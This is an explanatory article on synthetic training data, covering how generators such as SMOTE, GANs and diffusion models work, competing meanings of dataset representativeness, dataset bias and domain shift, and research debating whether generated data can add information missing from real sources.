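# Synthetic Training Data and Its Limits: Representativeness, Dataset Bias and Domain Shift

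## What synthetic data are and what makes a dataset representative

Synthetic data are examples that a program generates, such as a picture of a street drawn by a game engine. Real data, such as a photograph of a street, are recorded from the world. Developers use synthetic data to train and test machine-learning models for images, medicine and language. As early as 1987, Navlab, a self-driving vehicle, trained partly on 1,200 synthetic road images. Researchers disagree about how far synthetic data can substitute for real data, partly because the word "representative" has several meanings.

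A generator is the program that produces synthetic data. Some generators are built from human knowledge alone, while others are models fitted to existing records, called the source data. Van Breugel and van der Schaar (2023), in *Beyond Privacy*, reserve the term "synthetic data" for the output of fitted models. They exclude physics simulations and hand-written equations, which they regard as often over-simplified. Pilgram and El Emam (2025), in *Practical Applications of Synthetic Data Generation*, use the term more widely and note that a generator can run on published statistics and background knowledge without any individual records. The wider usage is more helpful because the two kinds of generator go wrong in different ways. A simulator builds in its programmers' assumptions about the world, while a fitted model reproduces the selection and labelling errors in its source data.

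### How generators work

The simplest generator is a set of rules. A program for synthetic patients might draw an age from a population table, then a disease with the probability epidemiologists report for that age, then test results typical of that disease. Simulators do something similar with equations. For example, a model of tyres and friction can produce sensor readings for a simulated skid.

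To make synthetic images, designers can build three-dimensional models of objects, arrange them in a virtual scene and choose a camera position and lighting. Rendering software then computes the picture. Because the scene file describes every object, the software can also output each object's exact outline, distance and category.

Tables of numbers allow a much cheaper method. SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique), which Nitesh Chawla and colleagues introduced in 2002, interpolates between records of a class that has too few. The algorithm takes one such record, *x*, finds its nearest neighbours within the same class, picks one of them at random, *x′*, and places a new record between the two:

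*x*_new = *x* + *g*(*x′* − *x*), where *g* is a random number between 0 and 1.

For example, one patient with a rare disease might be 60 years old with a blood pressure of 140, and another might be 70 with a pressure of 160. If *g* is 0.3, the synthetic patient lies 30% of the way from the first to the second, with an age of 63 and a pressure of 146. Nobody checks whether such a person would have the disease, and some interpolated records have values that are typical of patients without it.

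A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks that train together. One, the generator, turns random numbers into an image or a record. The other receives a mixture of real and synthetic examples and estimates whether each one is real. The generator learns from these estimates to produce more convincing output, and developers keep it after training. This procedure does not guarantee that the generator will produce every kind of example in the source data, and GANs often produce a narrower range.

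Diffusion models generate images by removing noise. During training, the developer adds random noise to real images in many small steps until nothing recognisable remains, and a network learns to estimate that noise. To make a new image, the network starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts its estimate. A user can steer the process with a text description, such as "a snowy street at night".

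Large language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. To create synthetic data, developers either prompt a model to write something new, such as a question and its answer, or give it an existing document to rephrase, which ties the output more closely to a real source. The Self-Instruct method used 175 human-written instructions to produce 52,000 synthetic examples. When each new model trains on the previous model's output, rare cases can disappear, an effect researchers call model collapse.

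### Why people generate data

The simplest reason to use synthetic data is to get more training examples. A model with few training examples tends to memorise them, and synthetic augmentation, which means adding synthetic examples to a real training set, may help. Often the developer only wants more cases from the tail of the distribution, such as uncommon diseases or road accidents. Developers may use rendered scenes for their labels, since outlining every object in a photograph by hand is slow and the renderer produces the outlines automatically.

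Privacy has a longer history as a motive for synthetic data in official statistics. In 1993 Donald Rubin proposed releasing fully synthetic census responses, so that no real household's answers would appear in the file. Pilgram and El Emam report that privacy is still the most common reason for synthetic data in the health care literature. Another motive is to correct bias, and van Breugel and van der Schaar distinguish two ways to do this. A designer can add records for a group that the source data under-represent, or constrain the generator so that an outcome, such as a parole decision, no longer depends on group membership in the way it did in the source data.

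These aims conflict. For privacy, synthetic data should follow the distribution of the source data while hiding individuals. A common technique is to limit how much any one record can influence the result, which is likely to affect rare cases most because they rest on few records. To correct bias, however, the synthetic data must deliberately differ from the source. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a synthetic dataset is realistic before specifying what it should represent.

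### The meanings of "representative"

Representativeness is how well a dataset reflects the target distribution, the population of cases the finished model will run on. Statisticians have argued about it for more than a century. When Anders Kiær proposed representative sampling to the International Statistical Institute in 1895, one critic replied that "one cannot replace by calculation the real observation of facts", as Chasalow and Levy (2021) recount in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*. The critic was objecting to an ordinary survey sample, which today counts as real data.

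In four papers from 1979 and 1980, William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller tried to sort out how the word "representative" is used. The papers trace how probability sampling grew out of what *The William Kruskal Legacy* (Fienberg, Stigler and Tanur, 2007) calls a "loose" notion of representativeness. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) lists the six uses they found. "Representative" can be unsupported praise for the data. It can mean that no selective force shaped the sample, that the sample is a miniature of the population in true proportions, that it consists of typical or ideal cases, or that it covers the population's variety. It can also be a placeholder for a sampling method described later. Machine learning has added another sense. Chasalow and Levy cite Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji, who use "user-representative" for datasets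 in which each subgroup has an equal share.

Miniature, coverage and equal numbers are different standards, and a dataset can meet one without meeting the others. Suppose, for example, that 90% of a population belong to group A and 10% to group B. A disease affects 10% of group A and 30% of group B, or 12% of the whole population. One in 200 people in group B has a rare variant of the disease that never occurs in group A. We can compare two random samples of 1,000 records, one that keeps the population's proportions and one that takes 500 people from each group.

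| | 900 from A, 100 from B | 500 from A, 500 from B |
|---|---|---|
| True proportions | Yes | No |
| Equal numbers per group | No | Yes |
| Expected share with the disease (truth: 12%) | 12% | 20% |
| Standard error of the disease rate in group B | 4.6 points | 2.0 points |
| Chance of containing no case of the rare variant | 61% | 8% |

The first sample closely matches the population but will probably miss the variant. The second describes group B much better but gets the overall disease rate badly wrong, so a model trained on it may overestimate the risk for the average person. Composition also affects test scores. A model that is right for 95% of group A and 60% of group B scores 91.5% on a test set with the first composition and 77.5% on one with the second, although its subgroup gap, the difference between the best-served and worst-served groups, is 35 points both times. The last row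 of the table assumes 500 real people from group B. If SMOTE generates 400 of them from the other 100, the groups are equal in size but the chance of missing the variant is still 61%.

Weights can correct the second sample's disease rate. If each record from group A counts 1.8 times and each from group B 0.2 times, the estimate returns to 12%. Jerzy Neyman relied on this idea in 1934, when he treated representativeness as a property of the sampling method and its estimates. In Chasalow and Levy's reading, a representative method can then produce a sample that is out of proportion. But choosing the weights requires knowing the true proportions. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) states that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. This limit applies to both real and synthetic data.

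Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard measured the trade-off on US census data. They drew samples of about 31,300 people from a training set of about 156,500 working Californians and fitted an income model to each sample. A miniature, matched on age, sex and race, gave a mean squared error of 0.79 on the logarithm of income, about the same as training on the full set. A coverage sample, which included more unusual people, gave a higher error of 0.83, but its predictions for White and Native American people were closer together, with a disparity of 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.24 for the miniature. The disparity was also smaller on a second measure, which allows for real differences in income. Neither measure shows that predictions became more accurate for Native Americans, who made up 0.9% of the state's data. The experiment therefore supports coverage mainly for people who want more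 equal predictions and will accept some extra error.

A sample can't match its population in every respect. Two sexes, nine racial categories and three age bands already make 54 cells, so a sample of 1,000 averages fewer than 19 records per cell. Ten more yes-or-no traits would make over 55,000 cells. Someone therefore has to decide which traits matter. Chasalow and Levy describe how badly this went in the case of *Middletown*, a 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana. The researchers wanted a city "as representative as possible of contemporary American life", but they chose one with an unusually small Black and foreign-born population and then left Black residents out of the results.

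Makers of synthetic data can aim for either a miniature or coverage, and they do not always say which. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard give the example of SynthBio, a set of synthetic biographies that its makers deliberately made more balanced by gender and nationality than the real collection it imitates. They also surveyed 108 papers that introduced datasets at a 2021 machine-learning conference. Of these, 66 appealed to coverage, 15 appealed to the miniature, and 10 simply asserted that their data were representative.

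### Dataset bias and the "Name That Dataset" game

A dataset is biased when it differs systematically from the target distribution in a way that a model can learn. The bias may come from where the images originate, how photographers frame their subjects, or the choice of images that don't show the object. For example, cars are easy to recognise if every picture without a car shows a kitchen. Dataset bias overlaps with social bias but differs from it. A collection of indoor furniture images may contain no stereotypes and still be a very poor sample of the visual world.

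Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, complained that some collections meant to represent the visual world had become "closed worlds unto themselves". To test this, they trained a classifier to play a game called "Name That Dataset", in which it used simple descriptors of edges and layout to identify which of 12 widely used datasets an image came from. If all 12 were fair samples of the same visual world, the classifier could only have guessed and would have been right one time in twelve, but it did clearly better. They also found that a model trained to recognise cars on one dataset did well on new images from that dataset and poorly on images from another.

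Over the next decade, researchers tried to remedy this by building larger and more varied collections. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) tested whether a neural network could still tell which dataset an image came from. The main test used YFCC (100 million Flickr photographs), CC (12 million captioned images from across the internet) and DataComp (a billion images from the web archive Common Crawl). Liu and He trained a network on a million images from each and tested it on 10,000 others from each. It identified the right dataset 84.7% of the time, while guessing would average 33.3%. A network with only 7,000 parameters scored 72.4%. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse labelled training images as they did the task, averaged 45.4%.

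As a control, Liu and He split YFCC at random into three pretend datasets. The network could memorise the training images but scored only about 33% on new ones, so the 84.7% reflects real differences between the collections. They also degraded the images to test whether the network relied on technical traces such as compression. Accuracy fell to 75.1% with heavy noise and to 68.4% at a resolution of 32 by 32 pixels, which they took as evidence that it used more than such traces. It remained unclear exactly what the network used, and *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) investigates the concrete forms of the bias.

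A later study, *What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026), attributes much of the result to image size. The three collections contain images of different native resolutions, and resizing them to a common size leaves faint marks. Saleknia and Sabokrou gave meaningless computer-generated textures to networks trained to identify which dataset an image came from. Of 1,000 textures at 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned between 746 and 831 to DataComp. An extra resizing step, which blurs the marks, cut accuracy on the real images from about 85% to about 70%. They then dropped the dataset labels and grouped the images by content, using features from a vision model called DINOv2. The groups matched the datasets only 46.95% of the time. The remaining separation reflected visible differences in content, with people and interiors in CC, product pictures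 in DataComp and outdoor scenes in YFCC.

The 84.7% therefore overstates how much the collections differ in content, but 46.95% probably understates it. Clustering groups images by whatever varies most, so it would mix three collections that differ modestly but consistently. A simple classifier trained with the labels reached 66.9% on the same DINOv2 features, though traces of image resolution remain in those features and may account for some of that accuracy. If a network can separate two datasets, they cannot both be fair samples of one population, but the result does not show which one is unrepresentative. Two datasets that no network can separate may still share the same bias.

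In synthetic data, technical artifacts matter as much as content. A model may learn the artifacts left by a renderer or diffusion model as readily as those left by resizing, but the rendering and diffusion artifacts will be absent from the real images it is later used on.

### Three kinds of domain shift

Domain shift is a difference between the distribution of a model's training data and that of the data it is used on. Standard supervised learning assumes that there is no such difference. The statistician David Hand, quoted by Chasalow and Levy, thought this assumption "perhaps more often incorrect than correct". Learning theory can bound the error that such a difference causes, but the kind of difference also matters. Here, *x* is the input and *y* is the correct label.

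In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(*x*), changes, but the relationship between inputs and correct answers, P(*y*|*x*), stays the same. For example, an app for identifying garden birds might be trained on sharp photographs taken in good light but used on blurred ones taken at dusk. The correct label for a robin is the same in both, but the training data contain few blurred, dimly lit robins. Rendered images typically bring covariate shift because their textures and lighting differ from those of photographs. The sample with 500 people from each group introduces covariate shift deliberately, by raising group B's share from 10% to 50% while keeping the disease rate within each group the same.

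Label shift is a change in how often each label occurs, P(*y*), while the distribution of inputs for each label, P(*x*|*y*), stays the same. Suppose every patient has either flu or a cold, and 80% of those with flu have a fever, compared with 20% of those with a cold. In summer, when flu makes up 5% of cases, a patient with a fever has about a 17% chance of having flu. In January, when flu makes up 40% of cases, the chance is about 73%. A model trained on summer cases will miss many flu cases in winter, though neither illness has changed. Developers also cause label shift when they generate equal numbers of healthy and diseased scans for a disease that few people have.

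Concept shift is a change in P(*y*|*x*), which means that the same input has a different right answer. A model trained on rents from twenty years ago to label flats "cheap" or "expensive" will label many of today's bargains expensive. Chasalow and Levy describe a similar dispute from the 1880s, when American life insurers charged Black customers the standard premium for two-thirds of the standard benefit, citing death rates from the 1870 census and other data. Campaigners replied that slavery had ended and that death rates could change. They also argued that equal treatment was a matter of right, whatever the death rates were.

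Reweighting can often correct covariate or label shift if someone knows the new proportions and the training data contain the relevant cases. It cannot correct concept shift, because the old labels are wrong for the new setting. A simulator with an outdated rule will repeat the wrong label in every record it makes, and only new real-world observations will reveal the error.

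## Three views of synthetic training data

Nearly everyone who writes about synthetic data agrees that collected data are often poor, but they disagree about whether a generator can repair the faults. Some researchers and organisations believe that designed data can be better than collected data. Critics reply that synthetic data inherit the limits of their source and make those limits harder to see. Others, including the body that oversees official statistics in the United Kingdom, consider synthetic data a useful supplement that users must keep checking against real data.

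### Designed data can be better than collected data

Van Breugel and van der Schaar start from the faults of real data, which may be private, unfair, unbalanced, unrepresentative or nonexistent. They ask whether machine learning has to accept this, or whether "realistic, customizable, synthetic data" could take the lead instead. They base their case on the premises that collected data do not deserve their status as the standard and that a generator gives its user more control than collecting data can.

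The first premise has plenty of support. Alexander Linden, an analyst at the consultancy Gartner, calls real-world data "happenstance" in the firm's *Is Synthetic Data the Future of AI?* (2022), because they don't include every combination of conditions that can occur. Test cars might film for years without recording a child running into the road during a snowstorm, but a developer can simulate that scene as often as they like.

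Even critics of synthetic data point out problems with real data. *Real Risks of Fake Data* (Whitney and Norman, 2024) mentions offensive labels on pictures of people in ImageNet, a widely used image collection, and a lawsuit against IBM for using a dataset of public face photographs without written consent. Some makers of face datasets have since withdrawn them. Real data are also expensive. For *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 people who develop generative AI and 10 specialists in responsible AI. One developer said that a cybersecurity expert might spend 45 minutes attacking a model by hand to produce a single test example. Automating the attacks costs little beyond the initial setup and the computing.

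Another developer said that with synthetic data "you have full control of what you're generating". Van Breugel and van der Schaar describe several uses for this control. A generator fitted to patients of all ages can produce an older population on request. It can also combine sources. Suppose a hospital has 300 records of its own and access to 200,000 from elsewhere. A generator could learn from the large set how symptoms and test results are related, and from the small one how the hospital's own patients differ, without anyone having to specify the differences. They compare testing with synthetic data to the wind tunnels and crash tests that car makers use.

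Van Breugel and van der Schaar also describe fairness as a kind of simulation, in which the generator learns from an unfair world and produces records from a fair one. The designer might use a common US benchmark for discrimination, under which a disadvantaged group should receive a favourable outcome at least 80% as often as the other group. If a lender approved 60% of men and 42% of women, the ratio would be 70%, and the generator would have to raise the women's rate to 48%. A publisher could do this once and pass the corrected dataset on to everyone who trains on it. But the researchers admit that a model can learn to make unfair predictions from a dataset that looks fair. To prevent this, the publisher would need to know where the model will run, which it may not.

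The World Economic Forum's *Synthetic Data* (2025) makes the same case. It suggests using synthetic data to represent missing groups in clinical trials, to correct lending decisions that disadvantage women, and to reduce racial bias in predictive policing. The policing example, for which the Forum cites no study, is the least convincing. Arrest records depend partly on where officers patrol, and making the records more demographically diverse would not add information about crimes that the police never recorded.

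GovTech Singapore's *Why Use Synthetic Data?*, an undated government guide, describes a more promising method, in which a generator recombines patterns it has learned separately. The generator could pair ordinary traffic with extreme weather, or typical symptoms with a rare complication, even if no record contains both. This works only if someone knows how the two interact. Drivers slow down on ice, so adding ice to a recording of summer traffic would teach a model the wrong behaviour. GovTech therefore asks for plausibility checks.

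Alys Woodward, also an analyst at Gartner, argues in Gartner's *Safeguarding Privacy with Synthetic Data* (2024) that synthetic data can be better than real data at preparing models for "the ideal or future world". In the same interview she says that unusual events missing from the original data will be missing from the synthetic version unless somebody creates them. The case for designed data therefore depends on knowledge from outside the source data, such as the physics of snow, the true make-up of a population or a decision about what counts as fair, which a generator can then turn into training examples.

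A small sample of real data rarely contains enough information to determine all the rules behind it, though enthusiasts sometimes claim otherwise. In September 2025 Kalyan Veeramachaneni, an MIT researcher who co-founded a synthetic data company, said in MIT News' *3 Questions* that developers can take a little real data and build a generator that captures "all the underlying rules and infinite patterns" in it. He also warned that bias in the real data can carry over.

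### Synthetic data inherit the limits of their source and hide them

In the United Nations University's *Algorithm Bias* (2023), Tshilidzi Marwala, the university's rector, calls synthetic data an "option of last resort". He argues that a system that detects cancerous cells should learn from images of actual cells, and that synthetic images would make it less reliable. He also sees a problem with using synthetic data to correct bias. Face recognition tends to work better for Europeans than for Africans because developers have collected more European faces. A generator of synthetic African faces would have to learn from the same collection that has too few real ones. Marwala thinks this can work only if the collection, though small, already includes every kind of person in the African population.

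That condition is more useful than the slogan. A generator can rebalance a collection that contains every kind of face in the wrong proportions, but it cannot learn a kind that is missing, just as SMOTE cannot supply a variant of a disease that none of its source patients had. However, Marwala offers no experiment to support his claim about cells, and he compares synthetic images with an adequate supply of real ones, whereas advocates usually compare synthetic data with the few real examples they can get.

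Whitney and Norman worry that synthetic data can make a dataset look more representative than it is, which they call "diversity-washing". One of them had built datasets to test face recognition under realistic conditions, because companies often advertise accuracy measured under ideal ones. Part of the test used software from Synthesis AI that generates faces, with settings for age, race, gender, hair, pose and lighting. When set to randomise race, the software produced faces that looked diverse at first glance and were split equally between men and women, but most were white. Users could control only the options the software's makers had built, and these lacked variations for Asian people, Middle Eastern people and Black women.

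Their other example is FaceSynthetics, a Microsoft dataset of 100,000 computer-generated people. Its faces derive from 511 scans, of which 30 are of Black men and even fewer are of Black women. Those 30 scans give thin coverage of Black men's faces, although they might be considered representative in this respect, since they make up about 6% of the total, close to the share of Black men in the US population. However many faces the generator produces, most of its information about how Black men's faces differ from one another comes from those 30 scans. The designers also had to choose hair and clothing, and they published little about how they did so. Whitney and Norman call the result "statistical diversity without representational diversity".

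Both examples concern what the datasets contain. Only a test on real faces can show whether a model trained on these datasets makes more mistakes on Black women. The worry about false confidence applies either way, because a buyer who hears of 100,000 varied faces is unlikely to ask about the 511 scans.

Something similar happens in text. One developer told Kapania and colleagues that when a language model writes as a member of a marginalised group, "it almost feels like a caricature of that group". The developer thought this was because outsiders write most of the text about such groups that a model learns from. Another developer wanted prompts that reflected a range of cultural identities but found that "all the responses were about tacos". A single example that mentioned Mexican food had ended up in the instructions and overridden the rest.

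The taco error was easy to spot, but subtler ones may not be, because the developers mostly checked synthetic data by scrolling through and reading some of it. One measured diversity by running the generator a thousand times and counting redundant outputs, which would not detect caricatures that differed from one another. Another team sorted outputs by the generator's own confidence and treated anything above 90% as high quality. One responsible AI specialist was especially worried about testing. If synthetic test cases misrepresent a minority, a good score may give developers false confidence that their model is safe for that group.

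Interviews can show that such failures happen, but not how often. The developers all worked in the United States, most of them with text, and they spoke in mid-2024 about models such as GPT-4 that are now far out of date. Newer models follow instructions better, but that does not change who wrote their training text. Kapania and colleagues refuse to call synthetic data inherently problematic, and they point out that many evaluations of AI systems might not happen without it.

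Critics and advocates also disagree about consent. Many developers like synthetic data because they do not have to ask anyone's permission to use it. One said their company had to delete real customer feedback after 30 days but did not have to delete a synthetic version. Whitney and Norman see this freedom as a loophole. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so much of the enforcement falls to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against deceptive business practices without proving intent. When companies have collected data deceptively, usually without proper consent, the FTC has required them to delete the data and any models trained on them. Losing a model can hurt a company much more than a fine. The FTC has taken this action against the photo storage company Everalbum and Kurbo, a WeightWatchers app.

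Synthetic data could weaken this remedy in two ways. If a company trains a generator on people's photographs and then trains a face recognition model on the output, the FTC has to trace the model back to the photographs, which is very hard without good records. If the faces come from rendering software, there may be no deceived customer, even though the software's makers often began with scans of real people. The FTC would then have to argue that the company's practices were unfair, which requires actual or likely harm to consumers. It made this argument successfully against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face recognition system falsely identified people in certain groups as likely criminals. Whitney and Norman think that if Rite Aid had trained the system on synthetic faces, the FTC would have had only the unfairness argument, and that it's unclear how far this argument would extend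 to less egregious cases.

This is a prediction about enforcement, and it applies mainly to data with an improper or untraceable origin. A company that trained its generator on photographs people had agreed to share for that purpose, and kept records to prove it, would not weaken the FTC's remedy. Whitney and Norman also suggest that communities could generate data to represent themselves. The specialists in Kapania and colleagues' study raised a second complaint, which better records do not fully answer. People whom a generator merely imitates have much less standing to object to how others use a dataset than people whose data are in it. One specialist added that a generator can depict a group well only if its training data contain plenty about that group, so protecting one person's privacy may reduce someone else's.

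In *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth*, Offenhuber (2025) asks how anyone would know that synthetic data were wrong. "Ground truth" usually means the reference against which developers judge a model's answers. People can try to trace a label in real data back to its origin, such as the pathologist who examined the tissue. Offenhuber argues that developers judge synthetic data by their results instead. If a vision model fails to recognise people in hats, a developer paints hats onto the training images and sees whether the model improves. The quality of the data then depends on how well they serve a particular purpose, which nobody can judge before using them.

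Offenhuber cites research that also complicates the critics' case. In it, improbable and even impossible training examples made models more robust, contrary to the common complaint of "garbage in, garbage out". A model trained on enough variety may handle real-world data as one more variation. He regards FaceSynthetics as an attempt to maximise diversity that may not reflect the real demographic mix. On this reading, a mismatch with the population is not in itself a defect, but the thin coverage that Whitney and Norman describe still would be.

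Labels are a bigger problem. Rendering software can label each object from its position in the scene, but when one AI model generates the examples and another labels them, the labels are only predictions. Offenhuber notes that there are often too many labels to verify in detail, and that people may trust them largely because a major technology company produced them. If developers also test the finished model against such labels, a high score shows only that its outputs match those of the labelling model. In one of his medical examples, by contrast, researchers trained a model on synthetic brain scans and then used it to recognise real tumours. Measuring how well it does this requires scans from real patients with a known diagnosis.

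### Synthetic data should supplement real data

The UK Statistics Authority considers synthetic data useful but dependent on the original data. It warns in its guidance that biases and gaps in the source data may reappear in the synthetic version, which will also contain errors of its own. A project that needs high-quality data may therefore have to use the real data. Outliers are a particular problem because they may be the most informative records in the dataset, but copying them closely could identify someone. The Authority advises producers to check the quality of synthetic data by comparing them with the original.

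The premise behind this advice is that nobody can predict what a generator will get wrong, but a comparison with real data can reveal it. However, comparing synthetic data with their source tests only how well the generator copied the source. If a household survey missed homeless people, a perfect synthetic copy would miss them too and still pass the test, while a version corrected to include them might fail. The Authority recognises the second problem, saying that removing bias distorts the data and reduces their fidelity, and it leaves users to weigh the benefit against their purpose.

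Gartner's Linden instead recommends checking the trained model's results against real data that people have labelled. This would catch the omission of homeless people, provided that the real test data included them. It would also allow a corrected dataset to pass. The World Economic Forum tells developers to combine synthetic data with real data for training, partly to prevent model collapse. Linden and the Forum both advocate synthetic data, so proponents of the first and third views seem to differ less in the precautions they recommend than in how much they expect from a good generator.

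The advice is hardest to follow where synthetic data would be most valuable, because developers often turn to a generator when real cases are rare or confidential, and so have little to check its output against. For confidential data, van Breugel and van der Schaar propose a partial solution in which a protected organisation would hold the real records, run tests on request and reveal only limited results. They also suggest using synthetic data to decide which real data to collect. If a driving model fails in simulated fog, for example, its developers know to spend their budget on filming real fog.

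Checking synthetic data also takes time. A developer told Kapania and colleagues that "people just don't want to do [the validation] right now" because everything is urgent. A few developers did check their data by running small studies in which experts such as doctors reviewed it, and by training models on small synthetic datasets to measure the effect on performance.

### The forecast of 60% by 2024

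Advocates and critics alike have cited Gartner's prediction that 60% of the data used for AI would be synthetic by 2024. Strickland (2022) repeated the figure in *Are You Still Using Real Data to Train Your AI?*, written for the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, and linked to a post of 24 July 2021 on the blog of Gartner's Andrew White. The post's web address refers to data "used for the development of AI and analytics projects". Strickland wrote more narrowly of data used to train AI systems, and gave no year. Gartner (2023) predicted that 60% of "data for AI" would be synthetic by 2024, up from 1% in 2021, but did not explain how it arrived at either number.

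Later sources gradually began to report the forecast as fact. In July 2023 Marwala, writing for the United Nations University, attributed the forecast to "some studies". *Insights from Publishing Open Data in Industry-Academia Collaboration* (2025) cites Gartner for a shift from 1% in 2021 to 60% in 2024. In September 2025 MIT News reported estimates that more than 60% of the data used for AI applications in 2024 had been synthetic, though it conceded that "concrete numbers are hard to pin down". None of these accounts mentions a measurement. In June 2024, halfway through the forecast's target year, Gartner published its interview with Woodward, who discussed what was delaying adoption but gave no figure for the synthetic share so far.

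Nobody appears to have measured the share, and it's hard to see how anyone could. Many AI datasets are secret, and the answer depends on what one counts. Suppose nine companies each train on a million real photographs, while a tenth trains on 20 million rendered images. About 69% of the images are synthetic, but only one company in ten uses them. Because a generator can easily produce another million examples, a share by volume is a poor measure of how much AI systems depend on synthetic data. Gartner's longer forecast, that synthetic data will "completely overshadow" real data in AI models by 2030, has the same problem. The interviews by Kapania and colleagues are better evidence that the practice has spread, because developers described using synthetic data at nearly every stage of their work, but interviews with 19 developers can't establish a percentage.

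### Where the views disagree about facts

Part of the dispute is about values, such as whether people should have a say over data that imitate them. Much of the rest depends on questions that theory and experiments can help to answer:

- Can a generator add anything useful that its source data lack? Marwala's dilemma about African faces assumes that it cannot, while GovTech Singapore expects recombination to help. Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues have analysed the question formally.
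- How well do models trained on synthetic images work on real ones, and how many real examples does it take to close the synthetic-to-real gap?
- When developers add synthetic faces or records for a neglected group, does the subgroup gap shrink for real people, or does the dataset merely look better?
- Does repeated training on generated data erode the tail, and can developers prevent this by keeping real data in the mix? The people Kapania and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how serious the risk is.
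- Can a synthetic test predict how a model will perform in the world? Some of the same interviewees considered synthetic data suitable for training, which tolerates some noise, but too risky for testing. Others believed the reverse.

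## Whether generated data can add information that the source lacks

A theorem called the data processing inequality limits how much information generated data can contain when the generator draws only on the source data. This seems to support Marwala's claim that a generator cannot make up for what its source lacks, but how much information a dataset contains is not the same as how much a model learns from it.

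### The data processing inequality

According to the inequality, processing data cannot increase the information they contain about the world. Let *W* be what a developer wants to learn about, such as the symptoms of a disease. Let *X* be the real data and *Y* the synthetic data that a generator makes from *X*. If the generator has no access to *W* except through *X*, then

*I*(*W*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*W*; *X*).

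The symbol *I* stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If half of all patients have a disease, a perfectly accurate test for it provides one bit of information about whether a patient is ill, and a coin toss provides none.

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof. One can add up the information that *X* and *Y* together contain about *W* in either order:

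*I*(*W*; *X*) + *I*(*W*; *Y* | *X*) = *I*(*W*; *Y*) + *I*(*W*; *X* | *Y*).

The term *I*(*W*; *Y* | *X*) is the information about *W* that the synthetic data add to the real data. It is zero because the generator made *Y* from *X* alone. The last term cannot be negative, so *I*(*W*; *Y*) cannot exceed *I*(*W*; *X*). A diffusion model can turn 1,000 photographs into a million different images by starting from different random noise each time, but the noise contains no information about *W*, so it doesn't raise this limit.

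*Y* can still be useful for training. Decrypting a textbook adds no information if you already have the key, but a student will learn much more from the decrypted version. Mutual information doesn't capture this difference because its definition sets no limit on the reader's computing power.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this assumption makes the inequality a poor guide to real learners. Its main example is AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Everything AlphaZero learned follows from the rules of chess and a short training algorithm, so by the usual measures it gained almost no information. Yet storing what it learned takes megabytes. A learner with limited computing power cannot work out good strategy from the rules alone, but it can learn some of that strategy from the generated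 games.

Finzi and colleagues also trained language models on data from cellular automata, in which a simple rule repeatedly updates a row of black and white cells. Each model saw a random starting row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 updates. One rule produced such regular patterns that the model soon had nothing left to learn. Another produced patterns so chaotic that the model made no progress. With a third, the model kept improving because the patterns were complex but partly predictable. The three rules were about equally simple and took the same computing power to run, so computation can create useful training data but often doesn't.

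Computation helps only with facts that already follow from the information the developer has. The rules of chess determine which moves win, but the records of 1,000 healthy people don't show the symptoms of a disease none of them has.

### A condition missing from the records

Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a certain condition, and a developer draws 1,000 patient records at random. The chance that none of the records includes the condition is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If that happens, a generator fitted only to these records has no examples of the condition to learn from, so the condition would be missing even from a million synthetic patients.

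There is also about a 37% chance that the records contain exactly one case. The generator could then produce variations on that patient, but a single case cannot show how symptoms differ from person to person. The developer would need about 3,000 real records to reduce the chance of missing the condition to 5%. A rule-based generator could include the condition without any records if its author had looked up the frequency and symptoms in a medical textbook.

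The recombination that GovTech Singapore recommends has a similar limit, because records cannot show how two traits interact if no record has both. Generating more synthetic data will not reveal such a gap either. In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) prove that if a generator labels everything correctly but misses some real cases, a sufficiently flexible classifier can be nearly perfect on the synthetic data and almost as wrong as possible on the missed cases. No test that uses only synthetic data can distinguish this classifier from a good one. To demonstrate this, they made 32,200 synthetic counterparts of real photographs with four image generators and built a classifier that misclassified at most 0.5% of the synthetic images but 99.25% of the real ones.

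They designed that classifier to fail. Ordinarily trained classifiers that made fewer errors on synthetic images also tended to make fewer on real ones. The theorem therefore shows that success on synthetic data does not by itself guarantee success on real data, but it does not show that failure is likely. Odunlami and colleagues recover a guarantee by assuming that neither the correct answers nor the classifier's outputs change abruptly between similar inputs. The possible error then depends on how many real cases lie far from any synthetic example.

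### Fitted generators and outside sources

Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, give a formal account of augmentation that separates these cases. A developer has a base dataset, drawn from a distribution *P*, and wants a model that works on a target distribution *Q*. The developer builds a generator from an "augmentation source" and adds its output to the base data. Augmentation succeeds if

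*L*_Q(*θ*_aug) < *L*_Q(*θ*_base),

where *L*_Q is a model's error on the target distribution, *θ*_aug is the model trained with the synthetic data and *θ*_base is the model trained without them.

Kulynych and colleagues call augmentation "bootstrapped" when its source is the base dataset itself. The source can also be external, such as another hospital's records, a model already trained on other data, or expert knowledge of cause and effect. When *P* differs systematically from *Q*, a bootstrapped generator will reproduce the difference and may amplify it. In the experiments they cite, bootstrapped augmentation did about as well as SMOTE or simply repeating the rare records, or slightly better.

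They conclude that researchers, including van Breugel and van der Schaar, have probably overstated what bootstrapped data can do for under-represented groups. But some of van Breugel and van der Schaar's proposals use an external source, as in their hospital example, where the generator also learns from records collected elsewhere. Even a single number, such as a group's true share of the population, can be outside information.

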